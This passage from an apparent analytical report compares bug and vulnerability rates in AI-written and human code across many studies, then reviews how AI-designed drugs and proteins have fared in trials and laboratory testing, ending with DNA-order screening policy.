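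It also matters who bears the consequences of a bad design. The EU directive avoids much of Tschider's problem by making the manufacturer liable, so a company can't escape an injured customer's claim by blaming the employee who approved the code. The directive does less to hold the maker of the AI tool liable. A licensed engineer could lose their career, so they have good reason to refuse a design they can't understand. An occasional kernel contributor risks only some goodwill, which may be why maintainers have had so much trouble with slop.

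The kernel's current documentation partly answers the objection because it calls for evidence as well as a name. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug should try to produce a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and maintainers may ignore a report that lacks one. The assistant must also build the fix, check that it works, state what it could not test, and leave the sending to a person. A maintainer can run the reproducer without trusting the contributor's or the model's understanding.

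## How AI-written code fails compared with human code

The kernel's maintainers argued for more than a year about labelling AI-written patches without knowing whether those patches failed more often than others. Researchers have compared AI-written and human code many times, but their results differ, partly because they count different things. Most count the findings of static analysers, programs that read code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. A finding may be a real fault, an untidy habit or a false alarm. Others count later repairs, and a few count vulnerabilities or outages.

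A comparison also needs human code measured in the same way, because human code has plenty of faults too and a fault rate for AI code alone is hard to interpret. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* recounts the best-known early study, from 2021–22, in which about 40% of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot completed were vulnerable. However, the researchers had built the tasks around dangerous weaknesses and had no human programs for comparison.

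### The same function, written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions that programmers had published on GitHub with versions written by three models. Each model was given a function's description and first line and asked for the rest. The study ran the same analysers on all four versions. The models were ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version from April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones.

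| Share of functions with at least one finding | People | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defects | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Python, security weaknesses | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security weaknesses | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

Averaged over the three models, AI code had about 4,000 fewer defective functions than human code in Python and about 22,000 more in Java. These averages are misleading because a different model accounts for each. In Python, ChatGPT did much better than people and the other two did worse. In Java, DeepSeek did far worse, ChatGPT did about as well as people, and Qwen did better. The models differed from people more consistently on security. All three wrote more functions with security weaknesses than people did in both languages, although Qwen's margin in Python was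 tiny.

Many of the "defects" would never make a program fail. Nearly half of the human defects in Python came from one rule against using parts of a program that are private by convention. Experienced programmers often break that rule on purpose. The models' most common Python defect was an unused function parameter.

The result also depends on whether one counts per function or per line, because ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 6.9 lines and the human ones 12.7. Leaving out the rule about private parts of the code, ChatGPT's code had fewer defects per function than human code (about 0.62 against 0.80) but more per 1,000 lines (about 91 against 63). Its security findings were more common by both measures, at 1.6 times the human rate per function and almost three times per line.

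Counting flaws per function is fair if ChatGPT did the same job in half the space. If it left out half the job, counting them per line is fairer, because missing code can't contain a flaw. In a follow-up, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) lean towards the second explanation and suggest that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs. They didn't run any of the functions, so this is an interpretation. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 Python functions, which therefore added no defects to its total.

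The study's design has biases in both directions. The human functions came from popular projects, where colleagues may have been correcting them for years, and the people who wrote them knew the surrounding program. The models had one attempt, with no tests and no view of the rest of the code, so the study compares first drafts with finished work. But the human functions were public, and some may have been in the models' training data.

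The follow-up added 280,518 functions in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and often make mistakes doing it. The human code had 13,565 findings of the highest severity, against 11,491 for DeepSeek, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for gpt-oss, a small open model from OpenAI, but the human functions were also longer, averaging 26 lines against 7 to 15 for the models. Adjusted for length, gpt-oss's rate was about a fifth below the human rate, Qwen's was about the same and DeepSeek's was three times as high. Qwen's true rate could be higher, because 16% of its C answers were empty or the analyser couldn't read them.

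### Newer models

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, on 600 tasks drawn from a set on which the older models had done badly. Claude's functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C, so it matters much less whether defects are counted per function or per line. Claude's functions had 933 defects, compared with 947 in the human versions.

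The analyser still found weaknesses in more of Claude's functions (30.2%) than human ones (22.7%). Most of the difference was in Python (28.0% against 15.5%). In C the difference was borderline statistically significant, and in Java it could easily have been chance. Serious weaknesses were clearly more common in Claude's code only in Python (7.5% against 1.5%). The researchers chose the tasks based on mistakes that models make rather than those people make, which probably biases the comparison against Claude, and they gave it one attempt at each. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that newer models have caught up with people on ordinary defects sooner than on security.

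*Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a study from Korea University, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 113 questions about C from the programming forum Stack Overflow, all posted after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each question three times, and the first version of each accepted answer served as the human baseline. The researchers counted calls to standard C functions that are dangerous when used carelessly, and how many of those calls the analysers judged unsafe.

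The models used such functions far more often than people did, between 1.9 and 2.7 times per answer against 0.5. But people misused them in 54% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5, 42% for Claude and 44% for Gemini. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.27 unsafe calls per human answer and between 0.85 and 1.0 per model answer, over three times as many. But the models' answers were also about three times as long, so the number of unsafe calls per 1,000 lines was almost the same, between 10 and 12 for people and all three models.

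The AI code is longer partly because the researchers told the models to write complete programs, while someone answering on a forum may post only the relevant fragment. The human sample is also small, with 57 risky calls, so the true rate of human misuse could be anywhere from about 41% to 67%, which includes Gemini's rate.

Asking GPT-5 for safer code removed most of the unsafe uses of functions that have a well-known safer replacement, but it did little for some other functions. One of these was misused in 13 files before the request and 12 after.

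### Code that programmers kept

Programmers throw away some of what a model writes and edit the rest. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' summary of their own study, describes 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. The team ran several analysers and checked each warning by hand, which was the slowest part of the work. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total.

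The 2% is far below the early Copilot figure of 40%. Ordinary requests rarely involve dangerous operations, and checking by hand removes false alarms. The team also says that AI code is about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' code, but its summary describes no human code measured in the same way, so the 2% doesn't establish this.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with a human baseline. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool with the code below, and matched 36,855 pieces of that code with human code of similar length from the same project. The human code dated from before the project's first known use of AI, so a model is unlikely to have written it.

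The AI code had 10.04 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 13.56 for the human code. The rates of high-risk findings were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. This is the most favourable large comparison for AI code, but it measures the models together with the people who selected and edited their output. Programmers who credit a tool in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't.

Two studies disagree about how the security of AI code compares with that of human code in different languages. Improta and colleagues found AI code weaker in Python and Java but, for serious findings, stronger in C. Mao and colleagues found the opposite, with more high-risk findings in AI code in C and fewer in Python and Java. The teams used different analysers, and one studied raw output while the other studied code that people had kept. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Until it is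 resolved, a development team has little reason to check AI code more strictly in one of these languages than in another.

Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after it was added to the codebase. AI and human code differed little in the first week. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI code needed more edits and slightly more fixes, and it took longer to stabilize. A small share of cases accounted for most of the extra work.

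### Changes that needed repair

Reviewers approve whole changes, so the rate per change reflects their work better than the rate per line. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared merged pull requests from five coding agents with those from people in popular projects in the first half of 2025, and counted how many needed a fix within 30 days. A later change counted as a fix only if it edited one of the same files and a language model classified it as repairing the earlier change. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the fixes the model identified were real.

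*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted reverts, which undo a change completely, for three agents and for people working in the same projects. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, published a count of the issues its own tool raised in 470 open-source pull requests.

| What was counted | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes fixed within 30 days (*Who Finishes the Job?*) | 2.34% | 3.68% |
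| Commits reverted, Claude Code (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Commits reverted, Aider (Khosravani and Mockus) | 0.90% | 0.17% |
| Commits reverted, OpenHands (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.03% | 1.38% |
| Issues per change (CodeRabbit) | 6.45 | 10.83 |

CodeRabbit's ratio of about 1.7 has been widely repeated, and *VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for a security check on AI code, cites it as evidence of the problem. The company benefits if people believe that AI code needs more review. The figure is also per change, and other researchers have found that agents' commits are larger than people's. If the AI-assisted changes in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, the rate per line would be the same.

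The independent figure for fixes shows a difference in the same direction. Within the same project, the odds that an agent's change needed a fix were 1.62 times those of a person's change. The margin of error (1.10 to 2.39) means the real difference could be slight or large. The estimate amounts to about 13 extra fixes for every 1,000 merged changes.

A second study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), used much of the same data but did not find the gap. It compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects, up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to have introduced bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The results may differ because of the programming language, the later period or the method of identifying bugs.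 Agents' merged changes in 2025 were probably somewhere between as good as people's and moderately worse.

The revert figures look better for AI, but they are hard to compare because a programmer who dislikes an agent's work can delete it before committing it, which leaves no revert to record. Agents also do different kinds of work from people. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 42% of people's commits in the same projects.

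Khosravani and Mockus give another argument that agents do not introduce more bugs than people. For bug fixes made by people, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code appeared a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, OpenHands 0.38 times as often and Aider 0.56 times. But this method counts only repairs by people, and agents frequently repair their own mistakes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, people made 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to people's changes. If the same split held here, agents whose commits were exactly as faulty as people's would have a ratio of about 0.31, which is close to Claude Code's figure and well below Aider's.

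*Will It Survive?* (2026) found that programmers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code, and that their reasons for modifying the two were similar. The study examined 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 projects, to test some people's suspicion that agents' code is disposable and soon has to be rewritten.

Problems in AI-written code can also persist. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced the problems that AI-written commits introduced and found that 22.7% of those an analyser could detect were still in the latest version of the project. In one case, Copilot introduced a weakness that could let outsiders run commands, and a programmer later removed it with Copilot's help. Whether 22.7% is high depends on how long problems in human-written code survive.

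Supporters of testing every design the same way argue that a patch's visible features are a better guide to its risk than its origin. Size is some help in predicting ordinary defects, since longer functions had more of them in every language that Improta and colleagues tested. After they accounted for length, measures of the code's complexity added little. Nothing they measured was more than weakly related to security weaknesses. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same when merged as those that didn't. The one useful sign was the number of commits it took to complete the change. Within a project, ten times as many commits went with about six times the odds of a fix.

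A rule based on size would therefore send reviewers to more of the untidy code but hardly any more of the insecure code. A rule based on what the code handles, such as logins or payments, avoids this problem because it doesn't require guessing where the faults are.

### Faults per developer

The rate per developer is the least studied of the three, though managers may notice it first. In an early experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 people did five short security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code than those without. The assistant they used is now several generations old, and the tasks were too short to show the effect of writing more code.

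Suppose a programmer merges 100 changes a year alone and 200 with an agent. At the rates in *Who Finishes the Job?*, about two of the programmer's own 100 changes would need a fix within a month, compared with about seven of the agent's 200. The number needing a fix more than triples, more because of the doubled volume than because of the higher rate per change.

If code per engineer rises 45-fold, as it has at Anthropic, faults per line would have to fall by about 98% for each engineer to be responsible for no more faults than before. No study has found that any model improves on human code by that much.

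More faults per developer can be an acceptable trade-off if each developer also delivers more. A team that delivers twice as many useful features with twice as many faults has the same number of faults per feature. But someone still has to find and repair every fault, and users are affected by the total number in a product, not the average per feature.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities and outages

All the figures so far come from reading code or its history. Another approach is to start with the damage and estimate how much of it AI caused.

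Researchers at Georgia Tech go through published security advisories and look for evidence that an AI tool wrote the vulnerable code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that they confirmed six such vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Out of 46,831 advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counted 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

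Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count of vulnerabilities traced to AI is a lower bound and not a ratio, because most AI-written code carries no trace of its origin. The count therefore doesn't show that AI causes under 0.2% of vulnerabilities. The team could confirm AI's part in about 20 of the more than 300 advisories for OpenClaw, a project that seems to be largely AI-written.

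The steep rise is also poor evidence that AI code is getting worse. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with some visible AI use, the share of commits with a trace of AI grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. More AI code will contain more vulnerabilities even if the rate of vulnerabilities stays the same. The count does establish that AI-written flaws, some of them serious, are reaching users.

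Outages are even harder to attribute. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October, reports on a survey by Undo, which sells debugging software. Of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large American and British companies, 81% said that their organisation had had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

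Undo's survey has no human baseline, so the figure is close to meaningless. Suppose AI writes a third of a company's code, that code is as reliable as the rest, and the company has five incidents in six months. The chance that at least one involves AI code is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. So one would expect a high percentage even if AI made no difference to reliability. Undo could have learned more by asking what share of incidents involved AI code and what share of the code AI had written.

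Other answers in the survey are more informative, if the leaders' estimates are reliable. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before the team fully understands it. Most (79%) said their releases were no faster than before AI, which would mean that their teams are checking and repairing more code without delivering software any sooner. 93% said that an AI tool's invented answer had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. A code analyser can't catch that kind of failure because no line of code is faulty. It resembles the Amazon incident in which an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice.

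AI's contribution to a failure can be unclear even when the cause is known. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the original source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, in a routine release. *VibeGuard* presents this as a cost of letting AI write software without close review, since Claude Code was reportedly built almost entirely that way. The immediate cause was a mistake in the settings that decide which files go into a release, made worse by a known bug in Bun, a tool for running and packaging programs. People were making that kind of mistake long before AI wrote code. The studies of functions would not have counted it, because every function in the release could have been correct.

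### More frequent, or different in kind

Command injection, in which a program lets outside input become part of an instruction to the operating system, is the clearest example of a failure that is more common in AI-written code. In the large Python comparison, people's code had 2,243 instances and the three models' code had between 7,318 and 13,419. Code from Claude Opus 4.8, which is two to three years newer than those models, still had 26 instances, compared with 8 in people's code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that command injection was also among the common weaknesses in AI agents' changes, even though all 675 changes it examined were about security. An analyser flagged at least one new problem in 15.4% of them. There is no matching figure for people's security changes, but one would hope for a lower rate in changes meant to address security.

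In C, errors that occur when two operations overlap are more common in models' code than in people's. This was true of the older models, and Claude had 18 instances against 9 for people. In Java, the older models also left debugging code and private information in logs far more often than people did. They may have picked up the habit from tutorials and examples, where it does no harm. The evidence on passwords and keys written directly into the code is mixed. The older models did this more than people in Java when they worked alone, but in Mao and colleagues' sample of real projects, the human code contained more of them.

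People still make some mistakes more often than AI models. Human C code had 29,164 instances of the most common memory error, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the models, although the human functions were much longer. Human Java code was more often too complicated, and human Python code failed to handle unusual conditions more often than ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's did.

AI-written code mostly contains the same kinds of mistakes as human code, but in different proportions. In Python, code written by people contained 45 distinct types of security weakness, as did code from ChatGPT and from Qwen, while DeepSeek's contained 43. These counts come from analysers, which, like reviewers' checklists, look for mistakes that people have made before. They would miss a kind of mistake that only models make until someone added a rule for it.

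Two kinds of failure may be characteristic of AI-written code. Models sometimes call libraries that don't exist, with plausible names that no typing error would produce. They also write functions that accept parameters and never use them, apparently because they copy the form of the request without doing everything it implies. People leave parameters unused too, but in Python they did so 27,000 times, compared with between 33,000 and 213,000 times for the models. Both failures are easy to detect automatically.

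The similarity between models is a greater worry for anyone concerned about the same mistake appearing in many products. Improta and colleagues measured how well the habits in one author's code predict those in another's, and the models' code was always closer to other models' code than to people's. Claude played no part in choosing the 600 hard tasks, but in 62.8% of them its code had the same type of problem that the older models had shared. Some of those tasks may lead anyone to make the same mistake. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that models always fail independently enough for a team to use one to catch another's errors.

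Missing code is the hardest failure to count. A function that never checks whether an account is closed may be short and tidy and have no analyser findings, and it will look better on every per-function measure than a longer one that does check. If the older models' functions were half as long because they left out such checks, the omissions improved their results. Claude's longer functions suggest that newer models leave out less, at least on those tasks. A reviewer has to know what the code was supposed to do to find what is still missing.

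## How AI-designed drugs and proteins have performed

Drug trials are better than code review at finding what a designer left out, because doctors record both expected and unexpected effects on patients. But trials take years, so AI-designed drugs still have a short track record.

### The phase I and phase II figures

The most quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which counted 75 molecules in human trials from the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of these molecules had completed phase I, and 21 of those (about 88%) had succeeded. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, gives the historical phase I success rate as 40% to 65%. Only ten of the molecules had completed phase II, and four of those (40%) had succeeded, about the same rate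 as for other drugs.

With so few molecules, the true phase I success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97%, and the phase II rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The apparent advantage also depends on the baseline. If AI-discovered molecules had the 70% phase I success rate that the FDA gives for drugs in general, there would be about a 4% chance of 21 or more out of 24 succeeding. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it may be much smaller than it looks.

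The definition of "AI-discovered" was broad. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the analysis included small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had found. People may have designed the molecules in the last two groups. Existing drugs have usually passed a phase I trial already, so a failure in another would be surprising.

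Meier, one of the paper's authors, works at Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies on adopting AI. The firm promotes the analysis in an article of the same title by Meier, Markey and van Langen. The firm benefits if AI looks good, though an author trying to flatter AI would probably not have published the 40% figure.

Success in phase I depends mostly on the molecule, and success in phase II on the choice of target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not made it easier to choose the right target. But AI programmes favour established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway, as *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes. If that explains their phase I success, the companies chose easier problems and the models deserve less of the credit. Comparing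 AI and conventional candidates for the same targets would help to separate the two explanations.

Some of the phase II failures may have had little to do with the drugs. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* notes that several companies dropped drugs for business or operational reasons. Companies drop conventional drugs for such reasons too, so correcting only the AI figure would be unfair.

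Later counts are larger but less informative. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a page from a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, cites an analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference that counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies in human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase I, but a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it, and "AI-enabled" may be an even looser label than "AI-discovered". The FDA's approval records can't resolve this, because they don't classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them.

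Other reviewers agree that the early advantage may not last. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* finds that AI-assisted compounds progress through trials at about the same rate as others, and Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cautions that the phase I lead might disappear in later testing. Researchers would need about 170 results to distinguish a 40% success rate in phase II from a 30% one with reasonable confidence, and Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten.

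Even if both figures hold, 35 of every 100 AI-discovered molecules would get through the first two phases, compared with 16 to 26 at the historical rates. That would be a valuable improvement for the companies, but it would still leave 65 failures for the trials to find.

### What happened to particular drugs

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the most interesting case because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. Its phase III trial will therefore test the choice of target, the part of drug discovery where AI has shown the least advantage. In the phase IIa trial, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors at 21 Chinese hospitals gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out, a measure of lung capacity, rose by an average of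 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the top dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

The trial was mainly a test of safety, and its groups were small. The plausible range was a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres for the top dose and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo, so the two ranges overlap. Side effects were only slightly more common with the drug, but the ones that most often made patients stop treatment were diarrhoea and liver problems. AJMC (2024) reported abnormal liver function when Insilico first announced the results.

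A conventional drug for the same disease shows why doctors want a larger trial. FibroGen's antibody pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase II trial with 103 patients, but in 2023 it failed in a phase III trial with more than 300.

The first patient in rentosertib's phase III trial received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, measuring how fast their lung capacity declines. The registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News that the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but then moves "with the speed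 of traffic".

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has the strongest results. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a trial against Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same target, 35% of zasocitinib patients and 14% of Sotyktu patients had completely clear skin, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027. AJMC (2026) reports serious side effects in 3% of patients on the drug and under 1% on placebo. Takeda said it saw no new safety signals.

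Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) describes the drug as developed using AI. Nimbus discovered it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds. However, the company's head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

Nimbus worked with Schrödinger, which sells physics-based simulation software and also develops its own drugs. One of these was SGR-2921, for acute myeloid leukaemia. Schrödinger stopped developing it in August 2025, after two patients died in the phase I trial and the company concluded that the drug had contributed to the deaths. If zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, SGR-2921 should probably count as a failure, since much the same kind of software helped to design both.

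Patients in an early leukaemia trial are usually very ill and have run out of other treatments, so deaths are common and doctors have to judge which ones the drug caused. Conventionally designed drugs have also killed people in early trials. In January 2016 a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France, died in a phase I trial of a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, and several others went to hospital. Neither case shows whether AI-designed drugs are more dangerous on average.

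Most of the other AI candidates that failed did so less dramatically and for ordinary reasons. DSP-1181 seemed safe in phase I, but its developers dropped it. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that Recursion found limited benefit from REC-994, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did not work well. A candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI failed in an early trial.

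### Has any regulator approved one?

The FDA has still approved no AI-designed drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on 18 November 2026.

In September 2026, China's drug regulator conditionally approved a COVID-19 pill from Westlake University for adults with mild or moderate illness. The university calls it the first original drug in China to win approval with the help of AI. According to *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (刘, 2026), an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the researchers screened a library of 49 billion compounds down to just over 100. They then used an AI model to choose nine to make and test, and six strongly blocked the virus's enzyme. The team spent two more years improving the best one, using each round of experiments to retrain the model. Discovery and human trials together took three and a half years.

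"AI-assisted" is the right term for the approved candidate because chemists made the original library and the model helped search it and guide later changes. Its approval still shows that an AI-assisted candidate can pass a regulator's review.

Under the broad definition that Jayatunga and colleagues used, the FDA may already have approved an AI-designed medicine. In February 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill, might treat COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised patients in May 2022. A month later South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on protein particles that scientists at the University of Washington had designed by computer. The scientists' software worked mainly by calculating physical energies, not by learning from examples. Whether an AI-designed medicine is already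 on the market therefore depends on whether "AI-designed" means that software chose a use for a drug, searched a library, calculated a structure or generated a molecule from scratch.

### Molecules that fail in the laboratory

Trials test only candidates that have passed a long series of cheaper checks. Molecules from generative models often fail these checks, for three main reasons.

Some proposed molecules have shapes that real atoms would not take. A model may put two atoms almost on top of each other, or bend a ring that should be flat. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2024) studied a related task, predicting how a drug sits in its target protein. They found that several deep-learning tools often gave physically impossible answers, and that none beat conventional software once those answers counted as wrong. Newer models do better but still make such errors. AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction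 model from Google DeepMind, got a molecule's handedness wrong, like a left glove in place of a right one, in 4.4% of its answers on the same test, its developers reported in 2024. Simple software can catch these mistakes in seconds by checking distances and angles.

Other molecules look reasonable but can't be made, or can be made only at very high cost. Gao and Coley found this problem in 2020, even in models that scored well on standard benchmarks. In a 2025 project to design new antibiotics, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked chemical suppliers about 80 of their model's candidates for one bacterium, and the suppliers could make only two. Chemists catch this failure when they plan the synthesis, and a drug that can't be made can't harm patients.

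The last problem is that a molecule may not do what the model predicted. Of the 24 compounds the MIT team made, seven killed bacteria selectively. That is a good result, because robots that screen ordinary chemical libraries usually find well under one active compound in a hundred.

Success depends heavily on how much people already know about the target. In a 2024 competition, 23 teams used computers to choose compounds that might bind to part of a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nobody at the time knew of any compound that bound there. Of the 1,955 compounds tested, 73 (about 4%) appeared to bind. After a further round, a second type of test confirmed only seven families of compounds, all of which bound weakly. By contrast, the Westlake team had six hits out of nine for a viral enzyme that many drug companies had already studied. Each laboratory sets its own threshold for a hit,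 so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

Ding Sheng, founding dean of Tsinghua University's pharmacy school, has noticed that as AI generates more molecules, more of them fail later, according to 母 (2026), in *AI制药能改变创新药“三个十定律”吗*. This would happen even if the failure rate stayed the same. The extra failures cost money, and laboratories have to decide which candidates to test properly. But the developer bears most of that cost, so it has a strong reason to add checks even if no rule requires them.

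### Proteins that do not fold, bind or go unnoticed

A designed protein has to fold into the intended shape before it can do anything useful. Some designs clump together, break down or never form properly in the cells that produce them. Laboratories check for this by making the protein and measuring how much stays dissolved and intact. Others fold well but don't bind to their target, which laboratories can usually detect within days using a binding test.

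Hit rates have risen quickly, but they vary a great deal:

| Report | What researchers tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pacesa and colleagues (2025) | Designs from the BindCraft tool, 12 targets | 10% to 100% by target, 46% on average |
| Chai Discovery (2025) | Antibodies from its Chai-2 model, 52 targets | 16% |
| Overath and colleagues (2025) | 3,766 designs collected from many projects, 15 targets | 11.6% |

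The tools' own developers reported the first two figures. The last is probably a better guide to what an ordinary laboratory could have expected from the tools of the preceding few years, though it also includes results from older tools.

Average success rates also don't show how much results vary between targets. Chai tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for only half of them. If every design had a 16% chance of binding whatever its target, almost all the targets would have had at least one success. The model must therefore have done well on some targets and found nothing for others, which is a good reason to judge a tool on the task at hand, as the tool-approval view recommends.

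Even if a designed protein binds its target, the immune system may make antibodies that clear it from the body or, less often, cause a dangerous reaction. Laboratory tests and software can flag some risky features in advance, but animal tests predict human reactions poorly because animals' immune systems react to human proteins that a person would tolerate. Developers usually have to wait for human trials and check patients' blood for antibodies.

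Scientists designed NL-201, a cancer drug from the American biotech company Neoleukin, by computer without copying the sequence of any natural protein. Neoleukin abandoned it in 2022 after patients in its phase I trial developed antibodies against it. Drugs designed to resemble human proteins can have the same problem. Pfizer's cholesterol drug bococizumab was an antibody designed to resemble human ones. Nearly half of the patients tested in its large final trials developed antibodies to it within a year, the drug's effect faded in many of them, and Pfizer gave it up in 2016.

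AI-designed proteins have a shorter clinical record than AI-designed small molecules. One of the most advanced is GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. It is now in two phase III trials of 786 people each, and the company expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028.

Every failure described so far has an existing test that can catch it, though some tests come late:

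| Failure | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Impossible shape | Software checks of distances, angles and handedness |
| Molecule that nobody can make | Synthesis planning, then an attempt to make it |
| Predicted activity is absent | Laboratory assay, repeated with a different method |
| Protein clumps or does not fold | Producing the protein and measuring its stability |
| Protein does not bind | Binding assay |
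| Poisonous effects | Cell and animal studies, then phase I |
| Immune reaction | Partly laboratory tests, mainly blood tests in human trials |
| No benefit to patients | Phase II and phase III |

The failures most typical of generative models are at the top of the table, where testing is cheap and does not involve patients. The failures further down are common to all drugs.

### Orders for synthetic genes

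Screening of DNA orders looks for deliberate misuse rather than designs that don't work. A laboratory that wants to produce a new protein usually buys the DNA encoding it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check orders for sequences that could help someone cause harm, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for them.

It is less clear than it seems whether this screening tests function or origin. Nobody can reliably tell what an unfamiliar sequence will do by reading it, so screening software mostly compares an order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. Resemblance is a clue to function that works well for natural sequences, because relatives with similar sequences often do similar things. The software doesn't check whether a person or a model wrote the sequence.

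Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned sequences, and that its developers then updated it. The update applies to every order, as supporters of testing every design the same way would want. A rule that required extra screening only for AI designs would be close to useless here, because the seller sees only the sequence and the customer, and someone planning harm would not disclose that they had used AI.

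Official policy has also been moving from screening sequences by their biological source towards screening them by their function. The 2024 US screening framework for federally funded laboratories initially covered sequences that matched regulated organisms and toxins. By October 2026 it was due to add any sequence known to contribute to disease or poisoning, whatever organism it came from. In May 2025, however, the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration again called for federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

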